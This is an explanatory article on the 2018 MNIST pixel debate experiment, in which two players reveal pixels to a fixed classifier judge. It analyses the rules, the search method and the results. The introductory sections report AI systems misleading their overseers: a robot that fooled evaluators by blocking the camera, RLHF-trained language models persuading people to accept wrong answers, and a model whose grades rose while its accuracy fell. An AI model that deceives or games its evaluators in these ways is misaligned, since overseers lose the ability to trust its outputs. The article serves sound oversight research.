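# The MNIST pixel debate: two players reveal pixels of a digit to a judge that cannot see it

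## What was the pixel experiment meant to test?

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) presented the MNIST pixel debate as a first, deliberately simple test of a proposal for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check for themselves. In this machine-learning experiment, two computer players see an image of a handwritten digit. The honest player always claims the true label, while the liar claims a false one and wins if the judge accepts it. The players take turns revealing single pixels to the judge, a third program that cannot see the image, which then decides between the two claims. The judge recognised 59.4% of digits from six pixels picked at random. When the two players picked the six pixels instead, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images.

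### Training by approval, and where it fails

The proposal grew out of a difficulty with training by human approval, a method suited to goals that are hard to write down as a formula but easy to recognise. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described a simulated robot that learned to do a backflip from about 900 human judgements. For each one, a person watched two short clips and picked the one that looked more like a backflip. The software built a model of what the person preferred, and the robot trained to score well on that model.

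The method works to the extent that the person can tell good from bad by looking. In another of the team's tests, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the evaluators approved. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. They could do so because they knew what the evaluators had missed, which nobody would know on a task that no one involved understands.

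Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, later measured the same failure in language models. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training by approval. They had a model choose between two answers to questions about long passages and argue for its choice, and they trained it to produce arguments that a model of human judgement rated highly. People then had three minutes, with the passage in front of them, to decide which answer was right. They erred on 42.9% of questions before the model was trained and on 58.5% after, which is worse than guessing. The model's own answers had barely become more accurate. When the model was wrong, people accepted its answer 41.0% of the time before training and 65.1% after. Three minutes is short for a passage of several thousand words, so these figures describe judges in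 a hurry, but a judge who lacks the time to check is in much the same position as one who lacks the knowledge.

The problem remains when a program replaces the person. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on competition-style mathematics problems while a smaller, weaker model graded its solutions. After an early improvement, the grades kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

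Irving and colleagues sorted tasks by how much help a human supervisor needs. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling an image. A person cannot perform others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. In the hardest tasks, a person may look at a finished answer and its explanation and still miss the flaw. One could train a second system to point out flaws, but it may be wrong about a flaw in a way the person also misses, and so on. They proposed debate as the natural end of this regress.

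### The debate proposal

In its simplest form the proposal has two AI agents and a human judge, and it runs in five steps:

1. Both agents receive a question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own chance of winning.

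In a zero-sum game, such as chess, whatever one player gains the other loses. The agents therefore have nothing to gain by deceiving the judge together, because if one gets away with a falsehood, the other loses. Debate is also a way to train the agents, and once they have learned to play well, a user can stop after the second step and take the answer.

The standard illustration of debate is a question about where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska. The other, Bob, answers Bali, which sounds warmer, and a judge who stopped there would side with him. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge's opinion may swing with each statement, and the debate ends when one agent no longer expects to change the judge's mind. The agents follow a single line of argument, where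 each thinks the other is weakest, instead of listing everything that bears on the choice.

How well a single line of play can stand in for all the others depends on how close the agents come to optimal play, in which each player makes the best moves available against an opponent who does the same. Irving and colleagues compared this to the board game Go, where the best opening move depends on a vast tree of possible continuations that no spectator could examine. A novice can still watch two very strong players finish one game, count the score, and take the result as evidence about the opening, because a strong enough loser would have found a better reply if there had been one.

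The three authors' central claim was that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that lies will probably lose to a capable opponent, and the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The authors hoped that self-play, in which a system improves by playing against copies of itself, would lead agents to that strategy, as it had led programs to play Go at a superhuman level.

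The claim holds in at least one mathematical case. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers lie below a number so large that the judge cannot count them. Bob thinks her total is wrong, so he asks for her count in the lower half of the range, which also fixes her count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and the error carries through each split until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. For a range of a billion numbers, this takes about thirty halvings. If Alice's total is correct, she can give correct counts at every stage, and Bob will have no error to point to.

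Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play and enough turns, a debate lets a judge limited to quick computations settle any question in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The same judge checking a single agent's answer can settle only questions in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. They offered the theorem as an analogy and did not expect practical systems to come close to its limit. The theorem also assumes that the judge performs its own small step without error, which a person may not do. They gave the example of a judge who already believes an agent's false opening statement and won't be persuaded by any true reply. They therefore treated the central claim as an empirical question to be tested in each setting.

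### Why they used pictures

The experiment used images because the obvious test, a debate in words, was not feasible in 2018. MIT Technology Review's *How can we be sure AI will behave?* noted that programs arguing with one another required better technology than existed, and OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that accompanied the paper, gave the same reason.

There was a second obstacle that better language models would not have removed. Debate is meant for agents that surpass their judge, and the systems of 2018 were mostly weaker than people at the tasks in question. The researchers worked around this by giving the agents information the judge lacked and limiting how much of it they could share. In their phrase, they replaced "thinks better" with "knows more". The players see the whole image, while the judge sees only the few pixels they reveal. The full image represents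 a body of information too large for a person to take in, and each revealed pixel represents one point in an argument.

The debate proposal already needed a way to handle questions that come with more material than a judge could read. One of the paper's examples is the question of whether a ten-gigapixel photograph of the sky supports a theory of the early universe. For such cases, Irving and colleagues let the agents reveal small parts of the material as they argue. The pixel game is the extreme version of this, with one pixel per statement.

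"AI safety via debate" adds the condition that the revealed material cannot be a lie. A debate about whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever shows the coin, because either agent can assert its side with equal ease and no further statement brings the judge closer to something it can check. The argument about primes, by contrast, ended in a single number that the judge could test. The pixel game meets the condition. A player chooses which pixel to reveal, but the judge always receives that pixel's true value, so a liar can mislead the judge only through the choice of pixels.

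The experiment also differs from the proposal in assigning one player the correct answer and the other a wrong one. In a real debate, neither agent has to lie, and both may defend the same answer. The researchers assigned the sides to find out whether a judge would favor the honest player or the liar. If the honest player beats every liar, honesty is the better strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would end up honest.

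For debate to work in practice, near-optimal play must also produce honest behaviour with the judges actually available, and machine learning must be able to find near-optimal play. The pixel experiment tests the first condition, using a program in place of a human judge. It provides little evidence about the second, because the players searched through possible moves with full access to the judge instead of learning the game.

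Debates in words have since become feasible. When Kenton and colleagues added a critic to their mathematics experiment and rewarded it for persuading the weak judge that a solution was wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was about two percentage points higher than without the critic. They had to limit the length of the critic's replies, because in earlier runs it had won nearly every debate by writing more. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) reported that human judges chose the right one of two statements 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% after. Weaker language models showed no consistent gain as judges. Both teams created the gap between debaters and judge by pairing a stronger model with a less capable judge. Hiding information remains the other common method,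 according to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). It is convenient because it leaves the judge's reasoning intact, but for the same reason it can imitate only part of the gap between people and a more capable machine.

### The digits and the judge

The images come from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits that researchers have used since the 1990s to try out image-recognition methods. It holds 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is a 28 by 28 grid of greyscale pixels showing a light digit on a black background, and has a label from 0 to 9. OpenAI called MNIST the simplest possible visual task.

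The judge is a classifier, a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes, here the ten digits. It first computes a raw score for each digit, called a logit, which can be positive or negative. A standard formula then turns the ten logits into probabilities that add up to one. The formula preserves their order, so the digit with the highest logit also gets the highest probability. In a debate between a 5 and a 6, the judge compares only the logits for those two digits, and the player whose digit has the higher one wins.

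Identifying a digit from the whole image is easy, and by 2018 good classifiers misread fewer than 1% of MNIST test images. The judge in the pixel game sees only six of the 784 pixels, or four in a harder version. The researchers trained it in advance on pixels drawn at random from the lit part of the digit. Six lit pixels often fit several digits. A few pixels along the bottom curve of a 5 might as easily belong to a 6, and the judge's verdict then depends on whether a player reveals pixels in the upper right-hand corner, where most 6s have no lit pixels.

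## How did the 2018 game work, move by move?

Irving and colleagues built and trained the judge first, then kept it fixed. They took its design from a beginner's exercise for TensorFlow, a machine learning library, and changed only the input.

### The judge

The design is a small convolutional network, a program that passes small filters across an image to detect local patterns of light and dark. In TensorFlow's *cnn_mnist.py* (2016), the code for the exercise, the first layer applies 32 filters of 5 by 5 pixels. The network then keeps only the strongest response in each 2-by-2 block, which shrinks the grid from 28 by 28 to 14 by 14. A second layer applies 64 filters, and the same step shrinks the grid to 7 by 7. A layer of 1,024 units combines the remaining responses, and a final layer converts the result into ten logits, one per digit. At each training step, the code randomly switches off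 about 40% of the 1,024 units, which makes the network less likely to depend on any few of them.

The exercise gives the network a single grid, the complete image, while Irving and colleagues gave theirs two. The first is the mask, which has a 1 for every revealed pixel and a 0 everywhere else. The second has the brightness of each revealed pixel and a 0 everywhere else. Because the players may reveal only pixels with nonzero brightness, a 0 in the second grid always means that the pixel is hidden. If they could also reveal black pixels, which have a brightness of 0, the judge would need the mask to distinguish them from hidden ones.

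The researchers trained the six-pixel judge on 30,000 batches of 128 images. This gave it 3.84 million examples, enough to see each training image more than sixty times. After each batch, a standard method called Adam slightly adjusted the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. The learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments, was 0.0001. Each time an image appeared, its lit pixels were drawn at random again, so the judge could not memorise one set of pixels per image. The four-pixel judge saw less of each image and trained for longer, on 50,000 batches. On random pixels, the six-pixel judge reached 59.4% accuracy and the four-pixel judge 48.2%.

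### Why the judge did not train alongside the players

The researchers trained the judge before the debates and did not let it learn from them, following an earlier experiment that also kept the two stages of training apart. *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) studied pairs of networks in which a teacher picks examples to convey a concept and a student guesses the concept from them. When both networks learn at once, they can settle on any code that works between them. For example, the teacher could show a giraffe to mean "dog", and the student would learn to read it that way.

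To solve this, they first trained the student on random examples, then held it fixed while the teacher learned to teach it. In one test, the concept was a rectangle and the examples were points inside it. A student trained on random points learned to guess rectangles that contained all the points it had received. The teacher then learned to give two points near opposite corners, as human teachers also tend to do. When the two networks trained together, the student still found the rectangle from two points, but the points had no clear relation to its shape. Pretraining the student and then letting both learn together did not help either.

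A private code would defeat the purpose of the pixel game, since the revealed pixels are supposed to be evidence about the digit. But Irving and colleagues objected to joint training for a different reason, which was that it "assumes knowledge of the truth at game time". Correcting a judge after a debate requires knowing which player was right, and debate is meant for questions where nobody knows that. The judge's first round of training also used true labels, but only to teach it what digits look like, and it involved no debates. In that respect, the judge is like a person who can weigh the evidence in a debate but hasn't been told the answer.

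The judge was trained on random pixels and then kept fixed, so it treats every mask as if its pixels were random. If a player reveals three pixels along one curve, the judge doesn't account for the player having chosen them to show that curve and nothing else. A judge trained on masks chosen by the players could learn to account for this.

### One game from start to finish

With the judge in place, a game with precommitment runs as follows:

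1. Both players receive an image from the test set, which the judge has never seen.
2. The honest player claims the true label and the liar names one of the nine false ones. Neither can change its claim afterwards.
3. The players take turns. On each turn, a player reveals one lit pixel that is still hidden.
4. Play stops after six pixels, three from each player, or after four pixels in the harder version.
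5. The judge receives the final mask, and the claimed digit with the higher logit wins.

The judge network's input is two grids that hold only the positions and brightness of the revealed pixels. It doesn't include the players' claims, which player revealed which pixel, or the order of the reveals. The claims are used only at the last step, to choose which two logits to compare. So the judge, unlike a person listening to two advocates, can't count a suspicious choice of evidence against the player who made it.

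The honest player is called honest only because it defends the true label. It doesn't have to reveal a fair sample of the image, so it picks whichever pixels will make the judge rate the true digit above the false one. The liar picks pixels to do the reverse.

Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with a handwritten 5 that can be mistaken for a 6. Alice, the liar, claims it is a 6 and reveals lit pixels along the bottom curve, while Bob says it is a 5 and reveals lit pixels from the top right corner. After all six pixels are revealed, the judge gives the 5 the higher logit, so Bob wins without having to dispute any pixel Alice revealed.

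The researchers ran the game with each player going first, because moving second is an advantage. Irving and colleagues gave a short argument for why. Suppose the honest player can force a win when it goes first. When it goes second, it can follow the same plan by ignoring the liar's latest pixel at each turn. It starts with the first pixel of its plan, then after the liar's second pixel it makes the planned reply to the liar's first, and so on. The final mask could have come from a game that the honest player opened and won, and the judge doesn't consider the order of the pixels. If the liar has already revealed a pixel that the plan calls for, the honest player can reveal any other pixel and treat that new pixel as the liar's. The same argument works for a liar who moves second. With perfect play, the second player can therefore do at least as well as it would have by going first, and it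 also has the last move, when every other pixel is already known.

### What precommitment changes

The researchers also ran a version without precommitment, in which the liar doesn't name a digit. The judge picks the digit with the highest of its ten logits, and the liar wins if that digit is wrong.

Suppose the judge's logits for a final mask of the handwritten 5 are 2.0 for the 5, 1.2 for the 6, 2.6 for the 8, and lower for the rest. If the liar committed to the 6 at the start, the honest player wins because the 5 has a higher logit than the 6, even though the judge's top digit is the 8. Without precommitment, the liar wins with the same mask, even if the liar didn't have the 8 in mind when the game began.

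A liar who had to precommit could also have named the 8, but the honest player would then have known the lie from the first move and could have looked for pixels that an 8 lacks. Precommitment helps the honest player by providing this knowledge, as a very small game shows. Suppose an image has only three lit pixels, a, b and c, and the players reveal one each, with the honest player going first. There are two possible lies, L1 and L2. The numbers below are the truth's margins, meaning its logit minus the lie's logit. A positive margin means that the truth beats that lie.

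| Pixels revealed | Margin over L1 | Margin over L2 |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | +1 | +1 |
| a and c | +1 | −1 |
| b and c | −1 | +1 |

The honest player wins whichever lie the liar has committed to. Against L1, the honest player opens with a, and the truth has a margin of +1 whether the liar answers with b or c. Against L2, the honest player opens with b, and the truth is also ahead after either reply.

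Now suppose the liar chooses between L1 and L2 only after the honest player has revealed a pixel. If the honest player reveals a, the liar reveals c, and the judge ranks L2 above the true label. If the honest player reveals b, the liar reveals c, and the judge ranks L1 above the true label. If the honest player reveals c, the liar can reveal a and win with L2, or reveal b and win with L1. The honest player loses in every case, although the image, the judge and the logits are the same as before.

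Precommitment lets the honest player choose its opening to suit the lie the liar has named. Without it, the honest player needs a single opening that works against all nine false digits. Such an opening would also work against whichever digit the liar named under precommitment. So with perfect play, precommitment can help the honest player and can never hurt it.

Irving and colleagues regarded precommitment as the truer model of debate and included the version without it for illustration. In their vacation example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob counters with Bali. Alice should lose if she then switches to Hawaii, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska. If she could keep switching, Bob would have to prepare for every destination she might name. The researchers argued that a short debate can settle a large question because a declared claim reduces the number of arguments the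 other side has to cover.

### How the players chose their pixels

In the three-pixel game, one can find the best moves by listing every possibility, but a real digit has far too many to list. For example, an image with 100 lit pixels allows about 1.2 billion six-pixel masks and about 860 billion sequences of six reveals.

The players therefore used Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which samples possible continuations of a game and concentrates on those that look promising. Each sample, called a rollout, starts from the current position and picks moves for both sides until the game ends and the judge evaluates the revealed pixels. The search then records the result for every move in the rollout. Later rollouts use this record to favour moves that have gone well for whichever player's turn it is, so each side plans against a capable opponent. After 10,000 rollouts, the player reveals the pixel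 that the rollouts tried most often. The other player then runs 10,000 rollouts of its own.

Within a rollout, a rule called PUCT decides which pixel to try next. It has to balance two aims, since a pixel with a good record deserves more attention, but a pixel with few trials may turn out to be better. Irving and colleagues borrowed the rule from an earlier Go-playing program. At each position it picks the move with the highest total of Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where

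U(s, a) = c × P × √(Σ N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

The symbols have these meanings:

- s is the position, here the set of pixels revealed so far, and a is a pixel that the player could reveal next.
- Q(s, a) is the average result, for the player whose turn it is, of the rollouts that chose a from this position.
- N(s, a) is the number of times that rollouts have chosen a from this position, and Σ N(s, b) adds up those counts over all the available pixels b.
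- P is a prior weight that says how promising a move looks before any rollout has tried it.
- c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The researchers set it to 1.

U is a bonus for moves that the search has rarely tried. With 100 lit pixels, P is 0.01. After 10,000 rollouts from a position, the square root of the rollout count is 100. A pixel that no rollout has tried then gets a bonus of 1, while a pixel with 99 trials gets 0.01. The search will return to the pixel with 99 trials only if its results are good.

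The 2018 paper gives only the formula for U and describes the search as maximising U, but the search almost certainly maximised the sum of Q and U, because it needs Q to favour good moves. P is the same for every pixel in this game, so U is always highest for the pixel with the fewest trials. Maximising U alone would spread the rollouts evenly over all the pixels regardless of who won, and the most-tried pixel would be no better than any other.

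A Go program of this type gets P from a neural network that has learned from earlier games which moves tend to be good. The pixel players carried nothing over from one image to the next. They gave every pixel the same P, one divided by the number of lit pixels in the image, and relied on the rollouts for everything else.

The rollouts come closer to perfect play near the end of the game. For a digit with 100 lit pixels, only 9,120 continuations remain with two turns left, fewer than the 10,000 rollouts. At the opening move, the rollouts can sample only a tiny fraction of the 860 billion possible continuations.

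The players had access to the judge itself. Every rollout ended with the judge's ruling on the actual test image, so a player could find out exactly how the judge would respond to any mask before choosing a move. A player that had learned the game from training images would have to estimate those responses, and would sometimes be wrong on new images. Irving and colleagues described their setup as the limiting case in which the players make no errors of that kind. The judge still makes them, because it was trained on one set of digits and classifies another. Access to the judge helps the liar as much as the honest player, since the liar can search for the pixels that this particular network misreads.

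### Nine lies and three seeds

The liar must commit to one false label but can choose which one, and some lies are much easier to defend than others. The researchers played nine separate games on each image, one for each false digit, rather than building a player to predict the best lie. The liar won the image if any of the nine lies won.

This test is slightly too strict when the players are imperfect, because the liar needs to win only one of the nine games. MCTS involves chance, partly because it breaks ties at random, so the honest player will sometimes lose a game it could have won. If the honest player had a winning plan against all nine lies but failed to carry it out 1% of the time, independently in each game, it would lose at least one of the nine games on about 8.6% of images.

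To reduce this effect, Irving and colleagues played three games for each lie and averaged the results. Each game used a different random seed, the number that determines a program's chance choices. They did not explain how they converted the average into a win or a loss for the image. Each image required 27 games for each order of play, or about 1.6 million rollouts at 10,000 for each of six moves. Averaging raised the honest player's win rate in six-pixel debates only slightly, from 87.7% to 88.9%.

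## What did the 2018 experiment find, and what do its numbers measure?

At both lengths of game, under both rules and in both orders of play, the honest player won on a larger share of images than the judge got right from random pixels. Irving and colleagues reported these results for the MNIST test set:

| Pixels | First player | Judge accuracy on random pixels | Honest win rate without precommitment | Honest win rate with precommitment |
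|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | honest | 48.2% | 51.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | liar | 48.2% | 68.4% | 86.7% |
| 4 | mean | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | honest | 59.4% | 67.4% | 87.4% |
| 6 | liar | 59.4% | 81.5% | 90.4% |
| 6 | mean | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Without the averaging over three games for each lie, the honest win rate with precommitment was 87.7% with six pixels and 83.8% with four. (The table also has an 83.8%, for four-pixel debates that the honest player opened, but that is a coincidence.)

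With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each rate is at most half a percentage point, so even the smallest differences in the table, just under 3 points, are probably not due to the choice of images. But the researchers reported only one judge for each length of game, so it is unclear from these results how much the rates would change if they trained the same network again from a different random start.

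### How much precommitment contributed

The step from 59.4% to 88.9% combines several changes, and the other figures make it possible to separate them:

| Change | 4 pixels | 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: random pixels | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| The two players choose the pixels | +11.5 points | +15.0 points |
| The liar must precommit | +24.1 points | +13.3 points |
| Three games per lie instead of one | +1.4 points | +1.2 points |
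| Result | 85.2% | 88.9% |

With four pixels, precommitment accounts for about two-thirds of the total gain. With six, it accounts for a little under half, about as much as letting the players choose the pixels. Irving and colleagues called precommitment "crucial" in both cases, which seems fair, though the case for this is much stronger with four pixels.

Without precommitment, if both players revealed pixels at random, the final mask would be random, so the honest player would win as often as the judge was right on random pixels, which was 59.4% of the time. When both players search for good moves instead, the honest player wins 74.4% of the time, so skill helped the honest player more than it helped the liar. This comparison is the best support in the table for the claim that honesty has an advantage, because only the players' way of choosing pixels differs between the two figures.

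The advantage nearly vanishes with four pixels, no precommitment and the honest player going first. The honest player then wins 51.0% of the time, 2.8 points more than with random pixels. The liar makes the last of the four moves and can aim for any of nine false digits, and searching helps it almost as much as it helps the honest player.

Precommitment raised the honest player's win rate most when the liar moved last. In four-pixel games, the increase was 32.8 percentage points when the liar moved last and 18.3 when the liar moved first. In six-pixel games, the increases were 20.0 and 8.9 points. This is probably because a liar who hasn't declared a digit can use the last pixel to help whichever false digit is closest to overtaking the true one.

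Precommitment also made the length of the game matter less. When the game went from six pixels to four, the honest player lost 14.7 points without precommitment and 3.7 points with it.

### The advantage of moving second

The honest player did better in every version when the liar went first. Without precommitment, moving second gained the honest player 17.4 points with four pixels and 14.1 points with six. With precommitment, the gains were 2.9 and 3.0 points.

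Irving and colleagues' argument that the second player has an advantage predicts the direction of this gap. It is called a strategy-stealing argument in game theory because the second player copies a winning plan made for the first. The argument is least obvious when the opponent has already taken the pixel that the copied plan needs, so an example of that case is useful.

Suppose the honest player has a winning plan for going first. The honest player opens with pixel a and, if the liar answers with b, continues with c. Now suppose the liar goes first instead.

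1. The liar reveals b. The honest player ignores this and reveals a. The mask is now {a, b}, the same as in a planned game where the honest player opened with a and the liar answered with b.
2. The liar reveals d. The honest player follows the plan for {a, b} and reveals c. The mask is {a, b, c, d}, the same as in a planned game where the liar answered c with d.
3. Suppose that in step 2 the liar had revealed c instead of d. The honest player can't reveal c again, so it reveals any other lit pixel, e. The mask is {a, b, c, e}, the same as in a planned game where the honest player revealed c and the liar answered with e. The plan was a winning one, so it must have an answer to e as well.

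After each exchange, the mask is therefore one that the plan could have produced, and at the end of the game the judge receives a mask on which the honest player wins.

The argument depends on several features of this game. The judge must ignore the order in which pixels are revealed and who reveals them. In step 3 the liar reveals c, while in the planned game the honest player does, and a judge that kept track of this might rule differently on the two games. Both players must also be free to reveal any hidden lit pixel, and they must have the same number of turns. In a game of five pixels, the first player would reveal three and the second player two, so the second player would have too few turns to carry out the first player's plan. A debate in words doesn't meet the first condition, because a listener knows who said what and when, and either side could have the advantage there.

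In the usual strategy-stealing argument, the first player steals the second player's strategy, rather than the reverse. In tic-tac-toe, for example, the first player can make any move and then play as if they were second, because an extra mark never hurts the player who made it. In the pixel game, a revealed pixel doesn't belong to either player, and one chosen at random may help the opponent, so the first player can't safely start with an arbitrary move.

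If both players were perfect, the argument would rule out images on which whoever goes first wins. Every image would then belong to one of three groups, and the win rates would give the size of each:

| Game | Honest player wins in either order | Whoever moves second wins | Liar wins in either order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels, no precommitment | 51.0% | 17.4% | 31.6% |
| 4 pixels, precommitment | 83.8% | 2.9% | 13.3% |
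| 6 pixels, no precommitment | 67.4% | 14.1% | 18.5% |
| 6 pixels, precommitment | 87.4% | 3.0% | 9.6% |

The actual players were not perfect, so these shares are approximate. Some images may be in the middle column because of flaws in the players' search rather than the game itself. The second player also moves last, so it only has to try each remaining pixel on the judge and keep the best one. The first player's final choice is harder to search because it has to allow for a reply. Weaker search by the first player would produce a gap in the direction the argument predicts, and the argument does not predict how large the gap should be.

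In a real debate nobody knows in advance which agent is honest, so the judge can't have the honest one go second. Irving and colleagues suggested three remedies for an unfair order of play. The agents could make their statements at the same time, or they could debate twice, once in each order, with the judge deciding who did better overall. The judge could also give one side a fixed bonus, as in Go, where the second player gets 6.5 extra points. They doubted that human judges could give scores fine enough for a bonus, but the pixel judge already produces logits, so one could add a constant to the first player's. In the experiment they reported the honest player's win rate in each order and the mean of the two, which is the rate at which the honest player would win if a coin toss decided who went first.

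### A win rate is not an accuracy

In the paper's abstract, Irving and colleagues described the experiment as "boosting the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%". In the body of the paper they wrote that a 59.4% accurate judge becomes an 88.9% accurate debate. The second wording is safer, because the judge is the same network throughout and 88.9% is not the share of digits that it recognises. The main six-pixel figures measure the following:

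| | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of pixels | random draw | both players | both players |
| Final masks per image | one | one for each order of play | a separate one for each lie, seed and order of play |
| Logits that decide the result | all ten | all ten | the true digit and the named lie |
| An image counts as a success if | the true digit ranks first | the true digit ranks first | the true digit beats all nine lies, each in its own games |

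The figures of 59.4% and 74.4% both measure how often the judge, looking at one mask, ranks the true digit first. So the players' choice of pixels raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 74.4%, or from 48.2% to 59.7% in the four-pixel game.

The precommitment figure instead measures how often the honest player can beat all nine wrong digits, each in a separate game with pixels picked to beat that digit. As in the earlier example of the handwritten 5, the honest player can win one of these games even when the judge's top choice is a digit that neither player claimed. There may be no single mask on which the judge ranks the true digit above all nine others.

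The test is easier for the honest player because it can prepare for one lie at a time, but harder because losing a single debate loses it the whole image. If every debate were a coin toss and each lie got one game, the honest player would beat all nine lies on about 0.2% of images, while a judge that guessed among ten digits would be right on 10%. An honest win rate of 88.9% is therefore further above chance than an accuracy of 88.9%.

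The remaining 11.1% is the share of images on which at least one lie succeeded. In the post that accompanied the paper, Irving and colleagues described it as the share of games that the liar wins. But each image involves nine lies, each debated separately against the truth. The liar therefore won between about 1.2% of debates, if only one lie succeeded on each image that the honest player lost, and 11.1%, if all nine did. The true figure is probably near the low end, because most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9.

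In the full debate proposal, each agent picks its own answer, and a user wants to know how often that answer will be right. On an image where the truth beats every lie in either order of play, a perfect player should claim the truth, because any lie would lose to an opponent who told the truth. With six pixels and precommitment, such images make up 87.4% of the total, which is the rate at which the honest player wins when it goes first. If the searches were close to perfect, agents free to choose their claims would give the right answer on at least that share of images.

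They might still tell the truth some of the time on the other 12.6%. The truth loses to at least one lie there, in at least one order of play, but that lie may lose to a second lie, which may lose to the truth, as in rock, paper, scissors. No single claim would then be best. Testing this would require debates between two lies, but the researchers always gave one player the true label. So the honest win rate is closer to a lower limit on the accuracy of such agents than to an estimate of it, and even the lower limit depends on how well the players search.

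### The missing comparisons

The only baseline in the 2018 paper is the judge's accuracy on random pixels. This is the right baseline for the games without precommitment, because random play would give the same result. The paper does not report the equivalent baseline for the games with precommitment, which would come from running nine debates per image in which both players reveal random pixels and the judge compares only the two claimed digits.

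The baseline can't be calculated from the 59.4% either. For example, the judge might be right about an image for 60% of random masks, with only two lies ever outranking the truth. If both outrank it on the same 40% of masks, each lie wins 40% of its random debates, and the honest player beats both with a probability of 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%. If each outranks it on a different 20% of masks, that probability is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. The baseline can therefore be well below the judge's accuracy or slightly above it.

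The baseline would also have to average over three games, as the experiment did. If a lie counted as successful only when it won at least two of its three games, the 64% in the second case would rise to about 80%, even though neither player had any skill. Averaging made little difference for the players who searched, probably because their games ended much the same way each time, but it could matter far more for players who move at random.

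The other missing baseline is a single agent that chooses all the pixels. In the post, Irving and colleagues compared six pixels "chosen half honestly and half maliciously" with six random ones. The debaters could see the whole image and consult the judge when choosing their pixels, so part of the gain could come from having an informed player pick the evidence rather than from having an opponent.

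One could test how much the opponent contributes to a debate by removing one of the players. Having an honest agent choose all six pixels would show how well the judge can do with helpful evidence, and having a liar choose them would show how easily the judge can be misled. The most useful version is consultancy, in which a single agent picks both the answer and the evidence. The agent would search for the best six pixels for each of the ten digits, then claim the digit that the judge rated most highly. How often that claim was correct could be compared with the debate results, as long as the agent searched no more than the two players did together. A similar result would suggest that the opponent contributed little. If the agent's claims were correct much less often, it would probably be because a liar's opponent in a debate reveals the pixels that expose the lie, while a single agent has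 no reason to reveal them.

*quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, a 2026 reworking of the experiment, makes the same criticism of the 2018 comparison. It adds a single agent and a judge whose predictions are averaged over many random masks.

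## Why does evidence that cannot be faked favour the honest player?

Irving and colleagues' intuition was that the honest player has an advantage because an image is more likely to contain pixels that make a convincing case for the true digit than for a false one. The rules of the game guarantee that the pixels are genuine, but not that the true digit has the stronger support, or that revealing this support in reply to a liar will change the judge's ruling.

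A lit pixel supports one digit over another only if it is lit more often in the first than in the second. To support the claim that the handwritten 5 is a 6, the liar might reveal a pixel on the bottom curve. If that pixel is lit in 60% of 5s and 72% of 6s, it favours the 6 by only 1.2 to 1. The honest player might reveal a pixel in the upper right. If that one is lit in 40% of 5s and 4% of 6s, it favours the 5 by 10 to 1. Three independent pixels like the liar's would together favour the 6 by about 1.7 to 1, so the honest player's single pixel outweighs all three.

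Strong evidence for a false digit also has to be rare. If a pixel is picked before anyone looks at the image, the chance that its brightness favours a particular false digit by 20 to 1 or more is at most 5%. Suppose the image is a 5. A result that favours 6 by 20 to 1 or more is at least 20 times as common in 6s as in 5s, so if it came up in more than 5% of 5s, it would come up in more than 100% of 6s. Evidence for the true digit has no such limit. A pixel that is lit in every 5 and in 5% of 6s favours 5 by 20 to 1 whenever the image is a 5.

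However, the liar picks pixels after looking at the image. Among 100 pixels, up to five on average could each favour the false digit by 20 to 1. The outcome therefore depends on how the best few pixels for the truth compare with the best few for the lie.

### The feature debate

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) introduces a mathematical model called a feature debate, based on the MNIST game. The model describes a world as a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1. In the pixel game, the world is the image and the features are the brightness values of its pixels. The question is about a function f that gives each world a value between 0 and 1. In a dispute between a 5 and a 6, for example, f could be 1 for a 5 and 0 for a 6.

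A debate with N rounds runs as follows:

1. Chance selects a world from a known probability distribution, and both debaters see all of it.
2. The debaters state their answers at the same time.
3. One debater, chosen at random, goes first. They then take turns revealing the true value of one hidden feature until each has revealed N.
4. The judge forms a final belief, which is the average value of f across all the worlds that match the revealed features, weighted by how probable each world is.
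5. Each debater's score is the distance between the opponent's answer and the judge's belief, minus the distance between its own answer and that belief.

The six-pixel game corresponds to three rounds and the four-pixel game to two.

In the pixel game, the program prevents players from misreporting a pixel. Kovařík and Carey gave a reason why debaters might not misreport features even if they could. Their judge can check one feature per debate. If a debater lied about a feature, its opponent could point this out, and the judge could then check that feature and penalise the liar. Lying would therefore be a losing move, so they considered only truthful reveals.

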